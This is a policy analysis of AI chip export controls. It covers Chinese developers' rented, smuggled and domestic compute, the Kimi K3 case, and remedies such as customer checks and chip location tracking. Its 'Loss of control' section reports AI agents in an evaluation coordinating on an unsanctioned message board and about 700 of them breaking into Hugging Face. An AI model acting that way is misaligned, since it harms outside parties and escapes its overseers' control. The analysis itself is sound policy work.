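Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. To estimate it, multiply the number of chips by the speed of each one, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. A data centre at the § 744.24 threshold has about 760 H100s, and each can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so 35 per cent of top speed is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site would complete

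760 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations.

The computation in the example is below the thresholds regulators have set. Under the EU's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required American developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. The example uses a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of the American one.

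DeepSeek-V3 is a less reassuring comparison. DeepSeek released this model in December 2024, and it came close to the best American models of the time. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

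6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek's figures cover only the final training run, and a company also needs compute for earlier experiments. Even so, a site at the threshold could repeat that run in about five months.

| Training run or reporting threshold | Operations | Time needed by 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | 4 days |
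| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 14 months |
| Executive Order 14110, other models | 10^26 | 12 years |

The top row weakens the claim that dangerous models need a lot of compute. The Biden administration set a compute limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on genetic and protein data than for other models, because a small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen. Chip controls aimed at frontier training would not catch a four-day job on 760 chips.

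Suppose a Chinese company rents just under the limit at each of ten unlinked sites. It would have about 7,600 H100s, which could do 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's figure, if they all worked on one model for 90 days. They could not do so efficiently without fast links between the sites, though developers are learning to manage with slower ones. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents, but that model was tiny by frontier standards.

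The company would do better to train its main model at home and give the ten sites work that divides easily. Such work includes small experiments, users' queries, and the part of reinforcement learning in which a model makes many separate attempts at a problem, before it learns from the successful ones. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to BIS, warned that Chinese developers might rent compute for small tasks to free their domestic chips for training. On this view, the rental is worth more than the number of operations done at the rented sites suggests.

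Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 2 × 10^24 operations matches the performance of a 10^25 run from about 19 months earlier, or a 10^26 run from less than four years earlier. The estimate comes from past language models and the pace could change, but any threshold that BIS sets at a fixed number of chips will allow steadily better models.

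Whether the loopholes matter depends on what "dangerous" means. If a model becomes dangerous once it can help an amateur make a biological weapon, chip controls can only delay the danger, because falling costs will eventually bring that ability within reach of small clusters. If the danger is that a rival army has better models than the American one, the difference between the two armies' models matters most, and better algorithms also help the side with more chips.

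The same ambiguity affects the Jakarta case. Tan thinks INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were enough to fine-tune an existing frontier model (adapt it with further training), but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates each Blackwell chip at about 2.5 H100s, so the Jakarta chips are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s. In 90 days they could do 1.6 × 10^25 operations, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek-V3's final training run used. But the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and could do about 200 times as many operations in the same period. Tan is right if a frontier model means one trained at that scale, but a company with the Jakarta chips could certainly train a capable model from scratch.

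### Huawei, licences and smuggling

Chinese companies could get a good deal of compute even if every rental gap closed. Huawei is the main legal source. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI used satellite images to count the cooling equipment at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated how much power its buildings could use. They inferred from Huawei's chip sales that the working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

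That is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2, and Cottier and Bye present this as evidence of how far behind China is. But under the same assumptions as before, 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete about 2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, and even the low end of the interval gives about 10^26. A Chinese developer with the whole campus to itself could therefore exceed the former American reporting threshold without any Nvidia chips. In practice, many customers share Huawei's chips, and Huawei's software may waste more of the chips' speed than Nvidia's software does.

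The supply of Huawei chips is the larger constraint. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. They think export controls on chipmaking make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

The rule that BIS issued in January 2026 allows case-by-case licences to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 directly to China, which covers Nvidia's H200. An H200 calculates at about the same speed as an H100 and has more memory. Exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States, and an exporter must show that American orders will not suffer. BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies outside China. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Hangzhou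 than in Singapore, even though BIS agents have been able to inspect a data centre company in Singapore and would find that much harder in Hangzhou.

So far the licences seem to have mattered less than their terms suggest, partly because Beijing has pressed Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips. Beijing was also reportedly considering its own import restrictions, and Tan described its response to the H200 offer as lukewarm. But a cluster that BIS licenses in China can train whatever a rented cluster in Japan can, and US officials cannot shut it down. Licensing such clusters is hard to defend alongside a strict limit on rentals, unless one thinks the newer Blackwell chips are what matter.

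The size of the smuggling trade is the most uncertain number. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That would be 1.2 million chips if they were all H100s, at about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, or 830,000 if they were all Blackwells, at about 130 kilowatts per 72-chip rack. The Blackwells would be equivalent to 2.1 million H100s. Either way, the smuggled chips would supply more computing power than the 907,000 Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, which are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

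The public evidence for this estimate is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. Some of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them, so a Taiwanese server sold through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are mostly legal to sell to China. Nanos and colleagues infer that many are AI servers because those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. They value the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

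The prices are good evidence that AI servers are arriving in large numbers, but they don't establish the 1.5 gigawatts, for which Nanos and colleagues also rely on private data. At the price Indosat paid, $11 billion would buy about 256,000 Blackwell chips, less than a third of the 830,000. However, the trade figures cover only 2026 and not every route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), the C4ADS study of how chips reach China, includes acquisitions by universities among the routes.

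High prices inside China suggest that smuggled chips are still scarce. The black-market price of a B300 rack was $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Buyers would not pay so much if they could easily rent the same chips abroad or buy them legally, so closing the rental gaps would probably push more buyers into the black market.

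### How much the gaps supply

Before November 2026, legal rental was one of the largest sources of compute for Chinese companies. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a South China Morning Post report, put their foreign cloud access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Tan wrote that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

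| Source of compute for Chinese companies | H100-equivalents | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rented from foreign clouds, 2026 | 1 million | Estimate relayed by ServerNews |
| Smuggled into China | 1.2 to 2.1 million | Converted from Nanos and colleagues' 1.5 gigawatts |
| Huawei 910C chips sold by March 2026 | 690,000 | Sales and speed figures from Cottier and Bye |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia | 90,000 | 36,000 Blackwell chips at 2.5 each |
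| Huawei's Horinger campus | 81,000 | Cottier and Bye |
| One site at the § 744.24 threshold | 760 | BIS's TPP limit |

These sources overlap, and none of the totals is precise. But one planned rental in Malaysia would have given ByteDance more compute than one of the largest data centres Huawei has built. The rental gap was therefore significant, and a rule that closed it could remove a large share of Chinese developers' compute, particularly for training.

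The gaps that remain after the November rule differ greatly in size. Replacing the 1 million rented H100s with sites just below the threshold would take more than 1,300 unlinked data centres, which no company could arrange discreetly, so such sites are useful only for extra capacity. The gap for American data centres is much larger, because export rules do not limit what a Chinese customer may rent there.

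Asian data centres have started to offer some of their capacity to American customers, to replace Chinese ones. A week after the rule took effect, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quoted the chief executive of Liquid Compute, who told Bloomberg that the data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". It is not yet known whether the Chinese customers will look for American data centres in turn.

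Before the rule, Nvidia had begun to limit overseas rentals itself. Downing reported that the company required its overseas cloud partners to keep 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers. If the quota applies to capacity, a partner with 10,000 B300s could still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, equivalent to about 12,000 H100s, or 16 times the threshold.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, drew more attention to rented compute than any other Chinese model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

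Within days, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". The GB300 is a Blackwell product. He called it "likely" that Moonshot used these chips to train its models, and alleged that it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, summarised the hardware claim as covering both purchased systems and time rented on foreign clouds.

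These accusations differ legally. Having Blackwell servers delivered to China would have required a licence that BIS had no intention of granting, but renting GB300s in Thailand was probably legal in the first half of 2026. BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing offshore rentals a few days after the post, and Stanciuc noted in early August that remote access was still not illegal. Kratsios offered no public evidence, and Bloomberg reported that he had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department.

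Documents that surfaced in November are more specific but do not show how Moonshot trained K3. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described financing papers, seen by Bloomberg, for 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang. A Beijing drone distributor owned the servers and had bought them from a company that mainly sells spirits. Moonshot would pay 432 million yuan (about $65 million) to rent them, roughly 350 per cent more than the going American rate. Moonshot denied any business relationship with the owner, and after Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

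If the documents are genuine, the deal dates from August, a month after K3 came out. It also covered only about 256 chips, assuming eight to a server, equivalent to around 640 H100s. That is below the § 744.24 threshold, though the threshold would be irrelevant in China, where the chips need a licence in any quantity.

In November, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models. Such traces may show what kind of chip a developer used, but not who owned it or whether it was in Shenzhen or Bangkok, so they cannot be used to tell smuggling from rental that was legal at the time.

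Nobody outside Moonshot seems to know how much compute K3 took. The parameter count isn't enough to work it out, because large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If K3 uses the same share as DeepSeek-V3, about 5.5 per cent, and Moonshot trained it on twice as much text, the final run took about 3 × 10^25 operations. About 4,000 Blackwell chips could do that in 90 days. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that one medium-sized foreign cluster would have been enough, as would less than 1 per cent of the chips that SemiAnalysis thinks smugglers have brought into China.

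Moonshot's own shortage seems to have been in capacity for serving users. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reported that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after the launch because demand strained its capacity. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* added that it mainly wanted capacity for running models but had also asked about training clusters. The November rule covers both kinds of work above the threshold, but running models for users is easy to divide among sites, so a company in Moonshot's position could do much of it below the threshold.

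### Copying from other models

Kratsios's distillation accusation matters because copying can replace some compute. Investigators from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that American firms were helping to supply training data.

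Distillation itself needs very little computing power. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in the campaign it blamed on three Chinese developers. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, a generous guess, that would be 80 billion tokens, about half a per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training text. By the rule of thumb above, training a model of V3's size on all of them would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, which 760 H100s would finish in less than a day.

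Chips still matter because a developer needs a strong base model before it can learn much from another model's answers, and producing that model takes most of the compute. DIGITIMES attributed K3 to months of work on model design and training techniques, which Moonshot's chief executive had described in March. Copying, better methods and restricted chips could all have contributed, and there is no public evidence of how much each did. But if the congressional investigators are right, stricter chip limits would do less than their supporters expect as long as access to American models stays open.

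### Military use by a rival state

Nationality is most relevant to the risk of military use, because the worry is about what a particular government will do. A Chinese company may have to help China's armed forces, which an American company will not knowingly do. The joint House report includes an annex on Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force.

Rented compute would help with only some military uses of AI. Tan says cloud compute is more than enough for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis, but autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions may need chips on site. A Chinese military laboratory would also have reason to avoid foreign data centres, where the owner or an intelligence service might be able to watch its work. It can instead use smuggled chips or Huawei's, and run a downloadable model that a civilian company trained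 abroad.

That last possibility is the best reason to worry about civilian rentals. The Chinese armed forces could benefit from ByteDance's or Moonshot's models even if neither company does business with the military. The importance of the gaps therefore depends on how much worse Chinese models would be without them. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. Most military systems take far longer than nine months to adopt a new technology, so the delay would achieve little for ordinary military uses.

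The gaps would matter a great deal if AI progress is about to speed up sharply through recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, describes the central disagreement as whether this will give the leading developer a decisive advantage or play out gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls expect a short period in which America's lead in compute matters most. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, treats recursive self-improvement as another step in ordinary development. Someone who agrees with Anthropic has much more reason to close the gaps, including those in the United States.

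### Misuse of models that anyone can download

After Moonshot released K3, nobody needed access to a training cluster to use it. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, stressed that the model still needs serious hardware to run at scale. A single user needs much less. Compressed to four bits per parameter, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of three servers with eight H100s each. Those 24 chips are about 3 per cent of the threshold and would cost about $300 an hour at Amazon's 2024 list price.

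A person planning a cyberattack with K3 would therefore look like any small business to a cloud provider. That person might also be American, and the House investigators found that Chinese models are already common in the United States. None of the tests based on headquarters, ownership or citizenship would stop such a user. Safeguards built into a downloadable model offer limited protection because users can retrain the model to remove them. Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to one of Meta's models in 2023 for less than $200.

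Screening can have an effect earlier, by slowing the developers who train these models and give them away. If stricter controls make the next Kimi model weaker or later, people who want to misuse it will have to wait, and defenders will have more time to repair software. This benefit is real but limited, because American and European developers also release downloadable models, and it ends as soon as any developer releases one that is good enough. Screening Chinese customers also addresses the problem only indirectly, since the problem comes from the decision to publish the models.

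### Loss of control

A model that acts against its developer's wishes is a risk wherever somebody builds or uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI, an American company headquartered in San Francisco, would pass every customer test that BIS uses.

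Nationality is a poor measure of how careful a developer is. Some Chinese developers may be less careful, and keeping compute from them may reduce the danger, but the best-documented incident happened at a company with more safety staff than most. A screening rule that treats American customers as safe does nothing to prevent this kind of accident.

A better argument is that closing the gaps would indirectly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, by making it safer for American developers to take more time. It rests on the view, which Goujon and Reynolds report and associate with Anthropic, that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. The argument is coherent, but if American developers keep going at full speed with a larger lead, the controls will have done nothing about this risk.

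### Whether renting preserves American leverage

Even people who worry about national security make a serious case for letting Chinese companies rent chips, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while Washington can't control a chip in Shanghai. Heim and Egan made this point to BIS in 2023 when they argued against a general ban. They noted that providers already track how much compute each customer uses for billing. A run of 10^26 operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost about $350 million, so a provider would be very unlikely to miss it. They proposed checking the identity of customers above a high threshold, cutting off those on the Entity List, and extending the restrictions if the models became dangerous.

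Tan adds that if the United States cuts off rentals while Chinese models are a modest threat, it can't use the same measure later in a crisis, and it encourages China to build its own chips sooner. Beijing could also retaliate, as it did with rare earths in 2025. Huang makes a similar argument, since he wants Chinese developers to keep depending on American compute.

The weakness of this case is that cutting off a customer does not undo training it has already finished. The customer keeps the model, so officials would have to notice a dangerous run while it was under way. They may not notice in time. BIS's enforcement staff, for example, began mapping offshore rentals only after Moonshot had released Kimi K3. Heim and Egan also assumed there would be identity checks and reports, which the government never put into force. Without them, Washington can cut off a customer but has little idea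 when to do so, particularly when the chips belong to a foreign provider that deals with its customer through a third party.

Tan mentions that many customers in Southeast Asia have reserved compute under contracts of five to seven years. These contracts make Chinese companies dependent on chips that American officials can influence, but they also make an abrupt cut-off costly for the countries where the data centres are. The first weeks of the November rule suggest that American officials do have this influence. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that banks have put loans for projects with Chinese tenants on hold and that Nvidia has told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

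Goujon and Reynolds estimate the ratio between the compute installed in the United States and the total available to Chinese firms by 2030 under different US policies. In their first scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Ratio of US to Chinese compute in 2030 | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
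|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent from American providers | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in either column. But Huang claims that the controls themselves push China into the right-hand column, while access to American chips keeps it in the left. If that is entirely correct, the ratio is 5 to 1 under either policy, and Washington would have given up the revenue and the ability to see what Chinese companies were doing without improving it. If controls make little difference to how fast China builds its own chips, the strict policy is clearly better at keeping a lead. Beijing was already pressing companies to buy domestic chips while they could rent Nvidia's abroad, which suggests that access does not slow its efforts as much as Huang hopes.

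## How rules could close the gaps

The main alternative to screening by nationality is to check the identity of everyone who wants a large amount of compute, wherever they come from. These checks would not stop any rental by themselves, but most other remedies need them, because nobody can add up a customer's orders or refuse a military laboratory without knowing who the customer is.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

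*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for such checks. A provider's duties would begin when a customer's total computing, measured in arithmetic operations, passes a threshold. Providers can calculate this total from their billing records without seeing the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. That threshold would have covered only a handful of developers.

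Some customers add chips gradually, so the provider would set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. It would cut off anyone who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

A company would have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors. For each beneficial owner, it would give a name, any aliases, a date of birth, a nationality, a home address and a government identity number. The provider would check these against official registries, ask what the compute was for and who else would use it, and keep records of every large order it accepted or refused.

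Only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile would be reported to the government. The suggested warning signs include being on the Entity List, having unclear sources of funding, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. But many of the others concern ties to a "country of concern", such as owners who live there, directors with posts at its research institutions, or logins from its internet addresses. Customers would therefore be checked regardless of nationality, but those with ties to a country of concern would be more likely to be reported. This suits people worried about China's armed forces, while people worried about careless developers anywhere would want the amount of compute alone to trigger a report.

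Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the government could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who broke the rules. The scheme would restrict only companies on the Entity List, so a Chinese company that BIS had not listed could still rent 10,000 chips in Virginia, but only under its own name.

The Delaware company with a Beijing parent would lose its main advantage, because the provider would have to record who owned it. The scheme would also record an owner who had cut a stake from 50 to 49 per cent to escape OFAC's rule, because it counts as an owner anyone with at least a 25 per cent stake or substantial control. It would miss visiting researchers, whose university is the customer, and nominees with convincing papers. Those papers are now harder to check because FinCEN permanently ended ownership reporting for US companies in August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The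 Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

### What later proposals changed

In their December 2023 comment, Heim and Egan adopted the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's executive order. No model at the time reached it, and in hindsight it looks too high to catch the rentals that later worried US officials. The table again assumes that chips reach 35 per cent of their top speed.

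| Threshold in operations | 760 H100s (the § 744.24 limit) | INF Tech's Jakarta chips | ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (Heim and Egan) | 12 years | 19 months | 5 weeks |
| 2 × 10^25 (about GPT-4) | 2.4 years | 4 months | 1 week |
| 10^24 (for comparison) | 6 weeks | 6 days | 9 hours |

A workable rule would count operations over a fixed period, because a total that never resets would eventually catch a hospital that rents a few chips for decades. With a one-year period, the 10^26 threshold would catch ByteDance but not INF Tech, and the GPT-4 threshold would catch both. Counting operations also fixes a weakness of § 744.24, which limits chip speed regardless of how long a customer keeps the chips.

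California came close to requiring customer checks without any nationality test. SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of the largest computing clusters to record the identity, payment details and business purpose of any customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would also have needed the ability to shut down that customer's work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the narrower law he signed in 2025 has no such requirements.

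Federal policy moved instead towards checking only foreign customers. The "robust due diligence" that BIS now requires for data centres abroad is close to what Egan and Heim wanted, but it only determines whether a shipment needs a licence.

Any new scheme would also have to define what counts as renting compute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate's version of that bill covers only bare servers. A customer could instead train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and settings. A scheme for cloud providers would miss anyone who buys chips outright, as Janford Realtor allegedly did, unless server sellers had to make the same checks. Egan and Heim left open whether large companies should monitor the compute they own.

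### What banking shows

American banks must identify every customer who opens an account, regardless of nationality. For a company, they must also identify one person who controls it and anyone who owns 25 per cent or more. Banks still have this duty even though the administration has ended most ownership reporting to the Treasury (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). A large cloud customer has therefore usually given its bank this information already, so the cloud provider would mostly be asking for copies.

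FinCEN is now revising the banks' duty. In a press release, the FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed a proposal that would give banks more freedom to concentrate on the greatest threats. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the changes concern immigration status as well as how often banks collect the information. Banking may therefore become a less clear example of a system that ignores nationality.

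The history also shows that reporting rules need enforcement. Banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but Egan and Heim recount that regulators did little to enforce the requirement and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston paid a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers avoided the reports by depositing $9,500 at a time. Courts disagreed about whether this was illegal until Congress made "structuring" a crime in 1986. Splitting money to avoid the report is a crime even if the money came from a legal source.

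A similar ban on splitting compute orders would first require Congress to mandate checks or reports above a set amount, because splitting can only be an offence if it evades a legal requirement. Congress would also have to define which orders count together, probably those placed over a year by all companies with the same ultimate parent. No agency now collects cloud orders the way FinCEN collects reports from all banks, so one would have to be given that job.

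Intent would be the hardest part to prove, because companies also spread their computing among several providers to get a better price, find scarce chips or keep working through an outage. A prosecutor would need emails or a run of orders that all stopped just short of the limit. The authorities have made bad mistakes even with cash, where innocent explanations are rarer. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses whose deposits came from lawful sales, and it changed its policy in 2014 after a public outcry.

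BIS could try to use existing law, because the EAR already forbid actions taken with intent to evade them. If a Shanghai company rented 600 H100s at each of two unlinked sites specifically to avoid § 744.24, BIS could call that evasion, but the company would answer that it stayed within the limit at each site. There was a similar argument over people who split cash transactions to avoid bank reports, until Congress made that a specific offence in 1986. A specific offence for splitting compute rentals would settle this one too. It would mostly deter brokers and providers, since American prosecutors can seldom arrest a customer in Shanghai.

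### Adding up a customer's orders

Pooling totals across providers would deal with split orders directly. The Shanghai company's two orders would then total 1,200 H100s, or about 19 million TPP, well over the limit.

Providers could send their figures to an agency, which would add them up. Heim and Egan suggested a milder version, in which American providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small orders from China might then show that developers were splitting their work, though regional totals would not identify the customers.

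For individual customers, they proposed that providers use a technique called private set intersection to compare their lists of customers near the threshold. In a common version, each provider scrambles its customers' identity numbers with a secret key and sends the results to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't matter, so a customer on both lists gets the same code on each. The providers learn which customers they share and nothing about the rest.

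The method finds only exact matches. A company group that signs with one provider through a Singapore subsidiary and with another through a Delaware subsidiary would appear as two customers unless both providers recorded the ultimate parent's number. Pooling therefore fails wherever the ownership checks fail, and it covers only the providers that take part.

Competitors who exchange information about customers risk breaking antitrust law. Egan and Heim thought this risk was manageable because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise concerns. Sending the figures only to the government would avoid most of the problem. But it would also give officials a detailed view of private companies' computing, which privacy advocates object to.

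### Resellers and large training runs

When a provider does not know who a reseller's customers are, the usual remedy is a contract that requires the reseller to run the same checks and keep the same records as the provider, or lose its supply of computing.

BIS already applies this remedy to chips licensed for export to China. Its January 2026 policy requires recipients to use "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register notice. A licensed data centre in Shenzhen must therefore check its customers, while no export rule requires a data centre in Virginia to do so. BIS would find compliance far harder to confirm in Shenzhen.

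Resellers object that a provider that learns their customers' names can approach those customers itself. A reseller could instead give the names to an auditor, or pass on scrambled identity numbers that would reveal only matches with a blacklist or another provider's list. Small resellers would bear most of the cost, and some would probably close or merge. Dishonest resellers would send false names, so providers would also need to check samples of them.

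Reports on large training runs would cover the work being done as well as the customer. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of any nationality to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a general-purpose model passes the Act's compute threshold. The rule relies on developers to report themselves. Officials could compare a developer's figure with its cloud provider's bills if they had access to them.

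A provider cannot easily tell training from answering users' questions, because both keep the chips busy. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested looking at the order, which shows how many chips a customer rents and how it wants them connected, since training needs fast links among thousands of chips. A report could also expose an insider, if a company learned from it that a huge run it had never approved was going on under its name. It would not reveal a model trained in pieces at scattered sites, or one trained on the developer's own chips.

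### Knowing where the chips are

None of these measures helps with chips that leave for China after the sale. The Chip Security Act would require some way to check whether exported AI chips have been diverted. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, company attestations, and location signals from the chips.

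Timing a signal would show how far away a chip could be. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, could pass, but one in Shenzhen could not, because the round trip of more than 5,000 kilometres takes at least 26 milliseconds.

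The smuggler's better options are to extract the key from the chip, which is difficult, or to disconnect the chip from the internet. Honest owners also disconnect chips for security, so any chip that doesn't respond would have to be inspected. Dummy servers like those in the Supermicro case could not respond at all. A lawful-looking cluster in Malaysia could pass every test while serving a front company.

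The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had privately said, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment, so this rests on Foster's word. His account is plausible, though, because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way.

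The wording of the bill may matter more than the technology. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among the options and gives the department up to a year to impose one. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a company could move or replace its servers beforehand. Attestations would be even weaker. The buyer in the Supermicro case allegedly signed false end-user papers, and would presumably have signed a false attestation too.

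That version also covers only chips exported or transferred abroad. A chip sold in Texas to a front company would have no tracking unless manufacturers put it in every chip, which might be simpler for them than making two kinds. Chips already abroad would generally be exempt until someone transferred them.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip export bills to it. The Chip Security Act appears to be one of them. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Neither was law as of 5 December.

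### Staff and money for BIS

Every remedy that BIS administers adds to its workload. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for fiscal year 2024, and the $450 million requested for 2027 would more than double that. Even $450 million is less than a fifth of the reported cost of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald found in 2023 that one BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

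Egan and Heim cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for a large training run. Only a minority have AI chips, but nobody has a complete list of those that do. BIS completes roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products, so visiting each site once could use up most of its capacity.

More officers would help most with smuggling and front companies, which are already illegal, but would not help with rentals that the law permits. Location signals could save officers some time by showing which sites to visit first.

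Paying informants might cost less than inspections. Egan and Heim suggested a whistleblower scheme like the one for money laundering, and in 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill to pay informants a share of the fines in export cases. In several smuggling cases, employees of a logistics firm or a server builder must have known where the goods were going. Informants would also help expose insiders at cloud companies, whom outside checks rarely catch.

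### Singapore, Malaysia and other hosts

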